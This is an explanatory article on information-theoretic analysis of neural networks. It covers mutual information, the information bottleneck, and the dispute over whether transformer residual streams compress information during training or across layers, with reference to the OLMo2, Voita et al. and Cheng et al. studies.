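# The information plane applied to transformer residual streams, and the dispute over compression

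## Mutual information, the information plane and the residual stream

The information plane plots how many bits a neural network's internal state carries about the network's input, on the horizontal axis, against how many it carries about the answer the network has to produce, on the vertical axis. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed the plot in 2015, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, used it to argue that deep networks first fit their data and then discard much of the information about their input. Other researchers have since applied the plot to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for every position in a text, called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers disagree about whether the information in that vector shrinks, whether it falls and then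 recovers, and whether the available measurements can settle the question.

### Entropy and mutual information

Both axes rest on Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty of a variable measured in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over every possible value x of the variable X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them.

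Mutual information is how many bits, on average, knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by as much, on average, as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

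Mutual information does not depend on how information is encoded. If an invertible function scrambles X, the result carries as many bits about Y as X did. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby consider this an advantage, because two networks that encode the same information in different neurons occupy the same point of the plane. They also acknowledge that a rule separating the inputs along a simple boundary can have the same mutual information as one that assigns labels almost at random, so mutual information alone does not measure how hard a rule is to learn or apply.

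The other fact that the dispute leans on is the data processing inequality. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that some process produces Z from Y with no other access to X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A photocopy of a photocopy can lose detail from the original page, but it cannot restore detail that the first copy lost. The inequality applies only if the second copier has no access to the original page.

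In an ordinary feed-forward network each layer computes its values from the layer below and from nothing else, so the condition holds at every step. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat each whole layer as a single variable, T₁ for the first, T₂ for the second and so on, and write the consequence as two chains:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

Ŷ is the network's prediction and Y is the correct answer. From the first layer to the last, the network's points can move only left and down. They can't move up because the raw input already holds all the information about the answer that the network will ever have. This tends to surprise people, since a deep layer seems closer to the answer than the raw input is. Later layers can put that information into a form that the final readout can use, but mutual information does not measure this improvement.

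### The information bottleneck

Shannon deliberately left aside the question of which information is worth keeping. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) addresses it by using a second variable, Y, to define what is relevant. The paper's example is speech. A transcript has entropy orders of magnitude lower than that of the sound wave and still preserves the words, but it loses most of the information needed to identify the speaker. Y could therefore be the transcript or the speaker's name, depending on whether the words or the voice matter.

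Given X and Y, the method looks for a representation T, computed from X and possibly with some randomness, that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The first term, the input information, is a penalty, and the second, the output information, is a reward weighted by β. One more bit of output information justifies up to β more bits of input information. At β = 0, output information has no weight, and the best solution maps every input to the same point. As β rises, the solution keeps finer distinctions among the inputs, provided that they bear on Y.

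Solving the problem for every β traces a curve across the plane. The curve shows the most output information a representation can have for a given amount of input information, so no representation lies above it. A representation below the curve contains more input information than is needed to predict the output equally well. Where the curve is smooth, its slope at each point is 1/β.

Ordinary training does not include this objective. Reducing prediction error increases output information, but the usual loss function has no term that penalizes input information. If trained networks do end up near the curve, something other than an explicit penalty must bring them there.

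### Eight inputs on the plane

For example, let X be one of eight equally likely words: *cat*, *cats*, *dog*, *dogs*, and the same four with a capital letter. Three binary features identify the word (animal, singular or plural, and capitalisation), so H(X) is 3 bits. Let Y be the verb that follows, *is* or *are*. Y depends only on whether the word is singular or plural, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit. The table shows where four representations of the word fall on the plane and gives the bottleneck objective for each.

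| Representation T | Input information I(X;T) | Output information I(T;Y) | I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the word | 3 | 1 | 3 − β |
| Number and capitalisation | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| Number alone | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the representation records that the word is plural and capitalised. That leaves two candidates, *Cats* and *Dogs*, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the representation has removed 3 − 1 = 2 bits. It also determines the verb, so its output information is the full 1 bit.

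Compression here means a fall in input information, which is a move to the left on the plane. Moving from the full copy at (3,1) to number alone at (1,1) removes two bits of input information without losing any predictive information. Moving from there to the constant at (0,0) is also compression, but it removes the one bit that was useful for prediction. A representation that kept only the capitalisation would sit at (1,0), as compressed as number alone but useless for choosing a verb. A leftward move therefore counts in a network's favour only if the height does not fall.

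The last column shows that, for any β, number alone scores better than the full copy by 2 and better than the two-feature representation by 1. It scores better than the constant when β is above 1, worse when β is below 1, and the same when β is 1. Raising β never brings the irrelevant features back, because β rewards only detail that bears on the verb. In statistics, number alone is called a minimal sufficient statistic, the smallest summary of X that loses no information about Y. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, points out that most distributions have no exact summary of this kind. The bottleneck method supplies approximate ones.

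T comes from X alone, so by the data processing inequality it can have no more information about Y than it has about X, and no more than X has about Y. In this example, the first bound is the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1), the second is the horizontal line at 1 bit, and together they form the whole bottleneck curve. In general, the true curve runs below the diagonal. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), which places large language models on the plane, still uses the diagonal as its bound and notes that it is looser than the true curve.

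The sharp corner at (1,1) exists because the word determines the verb with certainty. Suppose writers get the agreement wrong one time in ten. A full copy of the word then carries only about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the verb, and the curve bends smoothly. For β below about 1.6, a constant T is best. Each higher β selects a different point, where T records the word's number with some error. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby confine their analysis to noisy relations like this one, where the slope identifies a single point on the curve. Natural language is also noisy, since the preceding text seldom determines the next word with certainty.

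### The residual stream

A transformer language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table, the embedding. From then on every token position has a vector of fixed length. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, prefer the name "residual stream" for this vector, because each layer adds its result to what is already there and does not replace it. One layer's work comes to

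hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + attention output + MLP output

where hₗ is the stream at layer l. The attention step goes first. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that handles each position separately, then works on the updated stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every earlier layer. After the last layer, as Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) set out in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

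Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information the layer ignores stays there. This differs from the networks for which Tishby and Zaslavsky devised the information plane, where a layer passes on only what it computes and the rest is lost. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that layers read from and write to by linear projection. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An attention head (one of several that run in parallel within an attention layer) often works in a subspace of just 64 dimensions, so many heads can write to the stream without changing one another's results. Information in a subspace persists until a later layer removes it by writing its negative.

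Elhage and colleagues saw hints that trained models delete information from the residual stream. Some MLP neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read from, and some attention heads attend mainly to the present token with weights that would cancel what they read there. Elhage and colleagues describe these as possible deletion mechanisms that may operate only under certain conditions. Compression in a residual stream is therefore possible, but depth alone does not produce it, whereas in a plain feed-forward network it can.

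Attention is the step that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies each position's stream by a matrix to get a "value" vector. For each destination position, it then forms a weighted sum of the value vectors at the source positions, with weights that depend on how well the content at the destination matches the content at each source. It multiplies this sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the destination's stream. In a left-to-right language model, the sources are the destination itself and the positions before it.

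Elhage and colleagues analyse a transformer with no layers, in which no information moves between positions. The model embeds a token and converts the embedding directly into scores for the next token, so the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, as *Obama* follows *Barack*. Information about earlier words can reach a position only through attention. The data processing inequality therefore applies to all the streams of a layer taken together, but a single position's stream can gain information from one layer to the next because it also receives information from other positions.

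### Training trajectories and depth trajectories

A path across the information plane can be a training trajectory or a depth trajectory, and discussions of compression often conflate the two. A training trajectory follows one layer, or an average over layers, through successive checkpoints of a model. A depth trajectory follows the layers of one trained model from first to last.

Depth and training trajectories can point in opposite directions. For example, the layers of a three-layer feed-forward network might hold 3, 2 and 1 bits about the input early in training, and 3, 2.5 and 2 bits at the end. The early and final depth trajectories both run to the left, but the training trajectories of the second and third layers run to the right because those layers gain information about the input. Someone who looked only at the finished network would therefore report compression, although the third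 layer shows the reverse over training.

They also differ as evidence. In a feed-forward network, the data processing inequality rules out any rightward step with depth, even before training, so a leftward depth trajectory is not a sign of learning. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw output information drop sharply from layer to layer in networks that still had their random starting weights. No theorem requires a layer to lose input information during training, so such a loss needs an explanation. The 2017 paper became known for finding this loss.

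Studies of transformers also tend to measure change either over training or across layers. Conklin and colleagues follow OLMo2, a family of open models with published intermediate checkpoints, through pre-training. They average their entropy estimates over all layers, so each checkpoint becomes a single point, and their curves would not show a loss in the middle layers followed by a recovery near the top. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, go through trained models layer by layer, so their curves don't show how the models developed during training. Neither result can confirm or refute the other without a further argument connecting depth with training.

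### Choosing X and Y in a language model

In the eight-word example, it was clear what X and Y were, but a language model offers several candidates. For the residual stream at the last position of the text *The capital of France is*, they include the current token, *is*; the preceding context, which here means the whole text up to and including *is*; and the next token, most probably *Paris*.

If X is the current token, the depth trajectory starts at the far right, because the embedding identifies the token exactly and input information is at its maximum. It may fall in later layers and then rise again. If X is the preceding context, the same stream starts near the left, because it holds nothing about *France* before the first attention step. Input information can then grow as attention brings in the earlier words. The same model, measured at the same position and over the same layers, can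 therefore appear to compress under one choice of X and expand under the other. Y is normally the next token. The stream starts with only the information about Y that can be predicted from *is* alone, and has to gain enough from the context to favour *Paris* by the last layer.

Voita and colleagues trained the same architecture on three tasks, each with its own Y. For left-to-right language models, the input is all the tokens so far and the target is the next one. Masked models restore hidden or swapped tokens, so the target is the original token at the same position. For translation, they studied the encoder, which reads the source sentence and doesn't directly predict a label at any position. They define X as the whole sequence, but the input information they plot is about the identity of the token at one position.

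Conklin and colleagues start from wider definitions. They define X as the entire preceding context and Y as the entire text that follows, because during training the errors on later tokens also shape the stream at earlier positions. They then shorten X and Y to the same width, between one and four tokens, because most long contexts occur only once in any sample, which leaves nothing to average over. Most of their results use a width of one, so X is the current token and Y is the next.

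The diagonal ceiling is guaranteed only if T gets all its information about Y through X. Attention can add information about *France* to the stream at the token *is*, which gives the stream information about *Paris* that the token alone does not provide. So if X is only the current token, the data processing inequality does not guarantee that output information stays below input information, or below the information X has about Y. Both guarantees hold if X is the full preceding context.

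Accounts of transformers differ over the kind of trajectory and the choice of variables. Conklin and colleagues defend the compression view, which holds that a language model learns by discarding input information that does not help it predict, and finishes training close to the bottleneck bound. The abstraction-and-return view comes from Voita and colleagues' measurements on masked models. It holds that surface information (about the wording itself, such as token identity) gives way to more abstract content in the middle layers and returns near the output. Sceptics reply that the reported compression is not a general law of learning, and that much of it reflects the choice of activation function, the estimation method, or geometric compression, in which representations draw together or concentrate in few directions, whether or not information is lost.

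## The case for compression

Proponents of the compression view argue that a network should do better on new data if it has discarded details peculiar to its training examples, because those details are a distraction. In Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017), Naftali Tishby said that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting." The view began in 2015 as a theoretical argument about small samples. Experiments on networks with a few hundred connections followed in 2017, and in 2026 a group at Princeton and the AI company Cohere reported a similar pattern in language models with billions of parameters.

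### The argument from small samples

Tishby and Zaslavsky's *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) argues that a network should learn an approximate minimal sufficient statistic of the input, because most of the input's entropy is irrelevant to the label. An image's pixels, for example, hold far more information than the name of its category.

Their reason for not simply keeping the rest has to do with sample size. A network learns from n examples and never has access to the true distribution of inputs and labels, so a representation can appear more predictive on the sample than it really is. Tishby and Zaslavsky use an earlier result that limits this error to the order of

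K · |Y| / √n

where K is the number of distinct values the representation can take and |Y| is the number of labels. They then replace K with 2 to the power of the input information, which is roughly how many values the representation uses in practice. Each bit of input information that a layer discards therefore halves the limit on the error. Put another way, the same guarantee now needs only a quarter of the examples.

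The raw input has more information about the label than any hidden layer, but it also takes the most values, so the bound gives it the weakest guarantee. The claim that "compression is thus necessary for generalization" is stronger than the bound allows. The bound gives a reason to prefer compressed representations, but it only limits how badly a representation can generalise, and a representation with a weak guarantee may still generalise well.

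The 2015 paper contains no experiments. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to believe that the training algorithms of the time would reach the optimum, and they called for new ones. Conklin and colleagues credit the paper with predicting two phases of training, but the phases first appear in the experiments that Tishby published with Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in 2017.

### The 2017 experiments

To calculate mutual information directly, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby invented a task whose full distribution they knew. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns and an input entropy of 12 bits. The digits stood for 12 points on a sphere, and the label, 0 or 1, followed a slightly noisy rule that was unaffected by rotating the sphere. The patterns fall into 64 groups whose members are rotations of one another. The group, which takes at most 6 bits to specify, predicts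 the label as well as the whole pattern does, so at least half of the input information was unnecessary for predicting the label.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained plain feed-forward networks with up to seven layers, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each hidden neuron used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. They used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples.

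They measured information by binning: they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal intervals and recorded which interval each neuron in a layer fell into for each of the 4,096 inputs. Inputs that produced the same combination of intervals counted as the same state of the layer. The layer holds the full 12 bits if every input has its own combination, and 11 bits if the inputs merge into pairs.

They repeated the procedure for 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples. With 85% of the patterns as training data, output information rose quickly during the fitting phase, which lasted for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). During the compression phase, which lasted for the remaining epochs, up to about 10,000, input information fell slowly while output information mostly kept rising. The 50 networks followed very similar paths. A different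 rule without the rotational symmetry produced the same two phases.

The final layers also lay close to the bottleneck curve. For each layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the β whose optimal representation best matched the layer's learned representation. This β fell from layer to layer, as it should if deeper layers keep fewer details.

Their results with little data are less favourable to the view. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the fitting phase was similar, but the compression phase also removed much of the information about the label. They calculated this information from the true rule, so the network lost real predictive power, which they compared to overfitting. This result fits poorly with the 2015 argument, in which a small sample is the best reason to compress, because a network that has seen few examples has little evidence about which details are safe to drop.

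### Noise as the cause

Since nothing in the loss function rewarded compression, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that the randomness of the training procedure caused it. Each batch of examples gives its own estimate of how the weights should change. Early in training, the average of these estimates was much larger than the variation between them. At about epoch 350 the variation became larger than the average, and the weights began to move almost at random, within the limits set by the need to keep the training error low. They call the first phase drift and the second diffusion. Quanta Magazine illustrates diffusion with photographs of dogs, some with houses in the background. One batch strengthens the association between dogs and houses, another weakens it, and over many batches the network loses it.

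Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argue that random movement spreads the weights over the many settings that fit the training data about equally well, and that this maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input given the layer's state. Since the input entropy is fixed, the layer's information about the input must then fall. The explanation depends on the step from random weights to uncertainty about the input, which the paper states but leaves for rigorous analysis elsewhere. The paper's direct evidence is only that the gradients become noisy at about the same epoch as the layers turn left on the information plane.

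The same account suggests why depth helps. In simple diffusion, the time needed grows exponentially with the amount of compression. For example, compressing by 6 units in one step would take time proportional to e⁶, or about 403, while six layers that each compress by 1 unit would take about 6e, or 16. In the experiments, networks with one hidden layer still had low information about the output after 10,000 epochs, while networks with six had all of it within 400 epochs.

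Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought the phases were a general property of this kind of training, but wrote that someone should verify this on larger problems. They examined one larger problem, recognizing handwritten digits in the MNIST data set, but measured only the gradients, which also turned noisy. Tishby later told Quanta Magazine that a network with 330,000 connections had shown both phases on MNIST, in experiments not included in the paper. The 2017 study's information planes come from small synthetic tasks, although Conklin and colleagues describe it as a study of networks trained on MNIST.

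Other researchers soon disputed how general the result was, especially how much it depended on tanh. But *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) still presents fitting followed by compression as the typical course of training.

### From image files to language models

In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay that accompanies the 2026 paper, Conklin compares a language model to an MP3 or JPEG file. An MP3 encoder leaves out frequencies that people cannot hear. In a language model, next-token prediction determines which details matter, as human hearing does for an MP3. Conklin argues that generalisation follows from the loss of detail. Two slightly different recordings of a song may share almost no bits in a lossless format, but a good lossy format places them close together. Similarly, a model that stores similar things close together can respond sensibly to a new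 prompt because the prompt lands near others it can already handle.

The essay draws on two kinds of information loss that are easy to confuse. The first is the loss of training data. A model trained on tens of terabytes of text has only gigabytes of weights, so it cannot have stored all of that text word for word. The second is the loss of information about the text the model is currently processing, which is what the information plane measures. A model could have lost most of its training data and still carry every token of the current text through its residual stream. Evidence that input information falls therefore has to come from the residual stream vectors, not from the small size of the weights.

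Conklin and Smith had already taken such measurements on small transformers in *Representations as Language* (2024). The models had a two-layer encoder, a one-layer decoder and vectors of 64, 128 or 256 dimensions. They translated sentences into formal expressions, such as questions about films into database queries. On the film questions, the middle-sized model reached its ceiling on the training data by step 1,000. For thousands of steps afterwards, the average entropy of a single vector dimension slowly fell, and it fell furthest in the larger models. About 10,000 steps after reaching that ceiling, the model began to get some answers right on a harder test with unfamiliar combinations of words, although its final accuracy on that test was only 7.6%.

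Conklin and Smith interpret the second phase as growing resistance to noise, and compare it to Morse code. An operator who only has to tell a dot from a dash makes fewer mistakes than one who has to distinguish 26 letters, but the messages are longer. A larger model has more dimensions, so it can use longer messages with fewer distinctions in each dimension.

Lower entropy in each dimension shows that the vectors occupied less of the available range, which is geometric compression. It does not by itself show a loss of input information. During the second phase, the vectors carried less information about the individual token and more about the bigram (the pair of adjacent tokens) it belonged to. Conklin and Smith note that this late rise in bigram information differs from earlier work.

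Larger transformers also provide some evidence of compression. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) follows BERT, a masked language model, through fine-tuning. BERT went through an initial "unlearning" phase, then a quick fitting step, and then a long, less pronounced compression phase. The same estimator showed no interpretable pattern in ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks.

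### OLMo2 over pre-training

Conklin and colleagues applied the method to full-scale pre-training. They ran 10,000 samples from C4, a broad crawl of web text, through successive checkpoints of the OLMo2 models, with at most 512 tokens of context. Their soft-entropy estimator measures how widely the directions of the vectors are spread. It expresses entropy as a fraction of the maximum, so their plots use a scale from 0 to 1 instead of bits. They claim only that the values are comparable across models and checkpoints on the same data, not that they are the true entropy of the vectors.

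The model with 7 billion parameters (7B) went through two phases, measured with the current token as X and the next token as Y. Output information rose first. Input information then declined over most of pre-training while output information stayed high, so the model moved left towards the diagonal bound. The 32B model followed the same course. The 7B model also showed this pattern when Conklin and colleagues replaced C4 with exam questions or with a set of prompts and rated answers.

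The turn towards the bound came as the loss began to level off. Conklin and colleagues measured the 7B model's prediction error on 10,000 C4 examples, a fair stand-in for its training loss because C4 makes up a substantial part of its training data. The timing resembles the 2017 finding, but they acknowledge that the small networks in that work went through the same examples thousands of times and could fit them completely, while a language model often sees each text once and its loss levels off without reaching a minimum. They also did not measure gradient noise, so the match in timing does not test the 2017 explanation of why compression happens.

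Each point averages over all layers, so it can move left even when some layers gain information about the input, and the curves don't show how information changes with depth. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had plotted each layer separately.

It is also unclear how close the models come to the best possible trade-off. Conklin and colleagues divide each model's output information by its input information and call this ratio optimality. It equals 1 on the diagonal. They could compute the true bottleneck curve only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so they compare models with the diagonal, which is a looser bound. In the earlier example of noisy verb agreement, no representation can have a ratio above about 0.64. A rising ratio shows that a model is keeping more output information for each unit of input information, but not how much more it could keep.

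### Longer contexts

Conklin and colleagues repeated the analysis with two, three and four tokens of text on each side, which they call the bigram, trigram and quadgram levels. The vector always belongs to a single token, and only the length of the text they compare it with changes. They found expansion followed by compression at every length, and the models ended closer to the diagonal with longer text.

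At the trigram and quadgram levels, however, output information fell along with input information, so the leftward move is not clearly an improvement. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the input and output in language modelling come from the same distribution, whereas the pictures and labels in image classification have little in common. A single word still constrains its two neighbours differently, since an adjective usually follows a determiner and precedes a noun. But the three or four tokens before a point are much harder to distinguish from the three or four after it, and a model may be unable to drop information about one group without dropping information about the other.

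They do not test this hypothesis. If it is right, it also makes the ratio less informative at these widths, because two quantities that rise and fall together can stay close regardless of what the model discards. Rare sequences add to the problem, because a four-token sequence that occurs once in the sample corresponds to a single vector, whether it comes before or after the token. As more sequences become unique, the two estimates therefore approach the same value. Conklin and colleagues warn that their quadgram estimates are noisy, and some of them cross the bound. The token-level result is the clearest support for their view, because there input information falls without a matching fall in output information.

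### Model size

The 1B model behaved differently from the larger models. It completed the first phase, then oscillated for much of pre-training while moving slowly away from the bound. A larger share of its information was also about the current token rather than the context. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters, relative to the complexity of its data, to compress well. They say models with fewer than 7 billion parameters have difficulty doing so.

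Two other families with public checkpoints make this harder to maintain:

| Model | Course of pre-training |
|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | Expands, then drifts away from the bound |
| OLMo2 7B and 32B | Expand, then compress towards the bound |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Expands and compresses, but does not approach the bound as the larger OLMo2 models do |
| Pythia 1.4B | Expands, then compresses |
| Pythia 6.9B | Still expanding late in training |

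SmolLM2 fits the OLMo2 pattern, but in Pythia the pattern is reversed, and only the smaller of the two models compresses. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data. Both Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, 7.5% of what OLMo2 1B received. In their view, the 1.4B model could compress because it saw so little data, while the 6.9B model saw too little to finish expanding.

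This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the results were known. With two free factors, size and data, and only a handful of models, almost any ordering could be made to fit. A proper test would vary the amount of data at a fixed model size and look for the point where compression begins. So far, the OLMo2 results show that two large models compressed on this measure, and the Pythia results show that size alone does not determine whether a model compresses.

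### Where finished models end up

Most developers release only the finished model, so researchers cannot reconstruct its training trajectory. Conklin and colleagues placed 75 such open-weight models on the plane and found that they clustered in roughly the same region near the diagonal, despite differences in design and training data. They infer from this that compression is a feature of language-model training in general, not just of OLMo2.

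Endpoints alone do not show that a model compressed. A model that gained input and output information together, climbing along the diagonal from the start, would finish in the same place as one that first overshot to the right and then came back, but only the second would have compressed. The cluster is also far down the plane. At the token level, no open-weight model has an input information above 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. Conklin and colleagues estimate that the bound does not level off until about 0.7, so these models hold far less than all the information that neighbouring tokens share.

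## The case for abstraction and return

The OLMo2 curves average over all layers, so they cannot show where in a model information about the current token disappears, or whether it comes back. On the abstraction-and-return view, the middle layers replace information about token identity with information about grammar and meaning, and the late layers represent words again because the model has to output one. Voita and colleagues published the first analysis of how this information changes across a transformer's layers in 2019. Most later studies measured something else, such as the geometry of the vectors or how well a classifier can read them, so they support the view less directly.

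### Three objectives on one architecture

Voita and colleagues trained transformers with six layers and 512-dimensional vectors on left-to-right language modelling, masked language modelling and translation. The training text, architecture and starting weights were the same each time, so differences between the models should come mainly from the objective, although the masked model also trained for longer. They repeated the experiments with English-German and English-French data, ranging from 2.5 million to 38 million sentence pairs, and found the same patterns.

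The binning method of 2017 is impractical with 512 neurons, because almost every vector would have its own combination of intervals. Voita and colleagues instead collected the vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at each layer. They sorted these vectors into 10,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, and treated the cluster number as the state of the stream. If every cluster contained occurrences of only one token, the cluster number would identify the token, and input information would reach its maximum, which is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A cluster that mixes *is* with *was* lowers the figure. The method ignores differences between vectors in the same cluster, which can bias the estimates.

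In the left-to-right model, input information fell steadily from the first layer to the last. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less, presumably because the decoder requires that information to translate each word. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two stages context encoding and token reconstruction. They attribute the recovery to information that arrives from other positions through attention.

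They acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample, so they also checked the result with nearest neighbours. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of words that have similar embeddings, such as *are*, *was* and *were* for *is*. They counted how many of each vector's closest neighbours were occurrences of the same word. The resulting curves had almost the same shape as those from the mutual information estimates, including the masked model's recovery.

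The same technique gives some idea of what the middle layers contain. In the masked model, the words on either side of a token affected the position of its vector most at the second layer, and less after that. The token's syntactic category also became less important in the higher layers. In the left-to-right model, the vectors first gained information about how the token combines with the preceding words, then lost it as they gained information about the words to come. These results show that the middle layers gather context, but not all of it is abstract, since the identity of a neighbouring word is still surface information.

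### What the late layers return to

"Return to the surface" means different things for masked and left-to-right models. In the sentence *The capital of France is Paris*, a masked model has to output *France* at the position of *France*, while a left-to-right model has to output *is*. If information about a particular word grows in the last layers, the masked model is recovering the token it started with, and the left-to-right model is forming the next one.

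Even "recovering" needs a qualification for the masked model, because Voita and colleagues found the recovery on ordinary text, where no token had been replaced. The input and target tokens are then the same, so input information and output information are the same quantity. The two can differ during training, which selects 15% of tokens for prediction and replaces a tenth of those with a random token. If *banana* replaces *France*, the input is *banana* but the target is still *France*.

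Voita and colleagues measured these randomly replaced tokens separately. With depth, the representations lost information about the token the model received and gained information about the token it had to restore. The masked model's top layers are therefore moving towards the output token rather than recovering the input token, although the two are the same on ordinary text.

In a left-to-right model, the input and output tokens nearly always differ, so the trajectory across layers moves left and up on the information plane as input information falls and output information rises. The model returns to the surface only in the sense that its final layer holds information about a specific word. It also keeps some information about the current token, because adjacent words are related. If the residual stream strongly favours *is* as the next token, for example, some preceding words are more likely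 than others. But the fall and recovery reported in 2019 was found with the masked objective, whereas most large language models today are left-to-right.

### A peak in dimension

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from larger left-to-right models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They measured intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally without losing much information. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because two numbers are enough to locate a point on it. Similarly, a set of vectors with 4,096 coordinates can have a much lower intrinsic dimension.

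Cheng and colleagues estimate the dimension d by comparing the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its 2k-th. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to r^d, so the 2k-th neighbour is about 2^(1/d) times as far away as the k-th. That factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. They choose the d that best fits the ratios they observe, using a range of k over which the estimate is stable.

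They applied this to OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models, each with 32 layers and about 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of three text collections, they took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens and recorded the last token's vector at each layer. Intrinsic dimension was in the tens throughout, far below the vectors' 4,096 dimensions, and in every model it rose to a peak and fell again. The peak usually began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, but in OPT it came later, at about layers 17 to 23. A second, smaller peak appeared near the output, and in OLMo it was as high as the first.

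The main peak depends on learned structure in the text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low in all layers. Untrained models had no peak either. As Pythia-6.9B trained, the dimension rose in every layer and the peak became sharper. On Conklin and colleagues' measure, the same model was still expanding late in training.

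To find out what the peak layers contain, Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on each layer's vectors:

| What the probe had to detect | Change with depth |
|---|---|
| Length of the input sentence | Accuracy falls sharply from about the start of the peak |
| Presence of particular words | Accuracy falls before and during the peak, then partly recovers |
| Whether the sentence is well formed | Accuracy reaches its ceiling during the peak, then holds |
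| Whether the sentence makes sense | Accuracy reaches its ceiling during the peak, then holds |
| Whether two events come in a plausible order | Accuracy reaches its ceiling during the peak, then holds |

The second row is the best evidence here for a return of surface information in a left-to-right model. The recovered words come from the input, so their recovery is not simply the formation of the next token. Cheng and colleagues think it probably happens because preparing the output requires concrete word information again. But a probe measures usable information, so the late layers could be putting the words into a form that a small classifier can decode more easily, without adding any information about them to the stream.

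The last three rows suggest that the models keep their abstract content once they have it. Probe accuracy stays about level to the end, apart from some late rises in OLMo. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, a model can build up word information near the output without deleting the grammar and meaning already there. "Return" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the probe results give no sign that the models lose their abstract content.

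Cheng and colleagues also compared layers with a measure called information imbalance. For each sequence, they find its nearest neighbour at one layer and check how highly that neighbour ranks by distance at another. They average the ranks and scale the result so that it is near 0 when neighbours at the one layer are also close at the other, and 1 when they are no closer than random pairs. Sequences that were neighbours at the peak were often far apart at the first layer, but neighbours at one model's peak layer tended to be close at other models' peak layers too. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation. The result supports the weaker claim that this information no longer determines which sequences lie closest together.

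Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the start of the peak and the average prediction error was 0.65. But there were only five models, each from a different family, so many other differences between them could have produced this correlation.

### Where the dimension falls instead

The peak makes it hard to equate abstraction with geometric compression. Cheng and colleagues found the highest dimension in the middle layers, where it should be lowest if models formed abstract content by compressing their vectors into fewer directions.

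Valeriani and colleagues had earlier found the opposite pattern, with semantic content located at a low point in dimensionality between two peaks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from method, since the earlier study averaged the vectors of all tokens and tested for meaning with nearest neighbours.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, report a fall in dimension in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. They used the last-position vector from each step as the model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. They also report that probes recovered token identity less well from what the middle layers add to the stream. Like Cheng and colleagues, they associate the middle layers with abstract content, but they treat low dimension as the sign of it.

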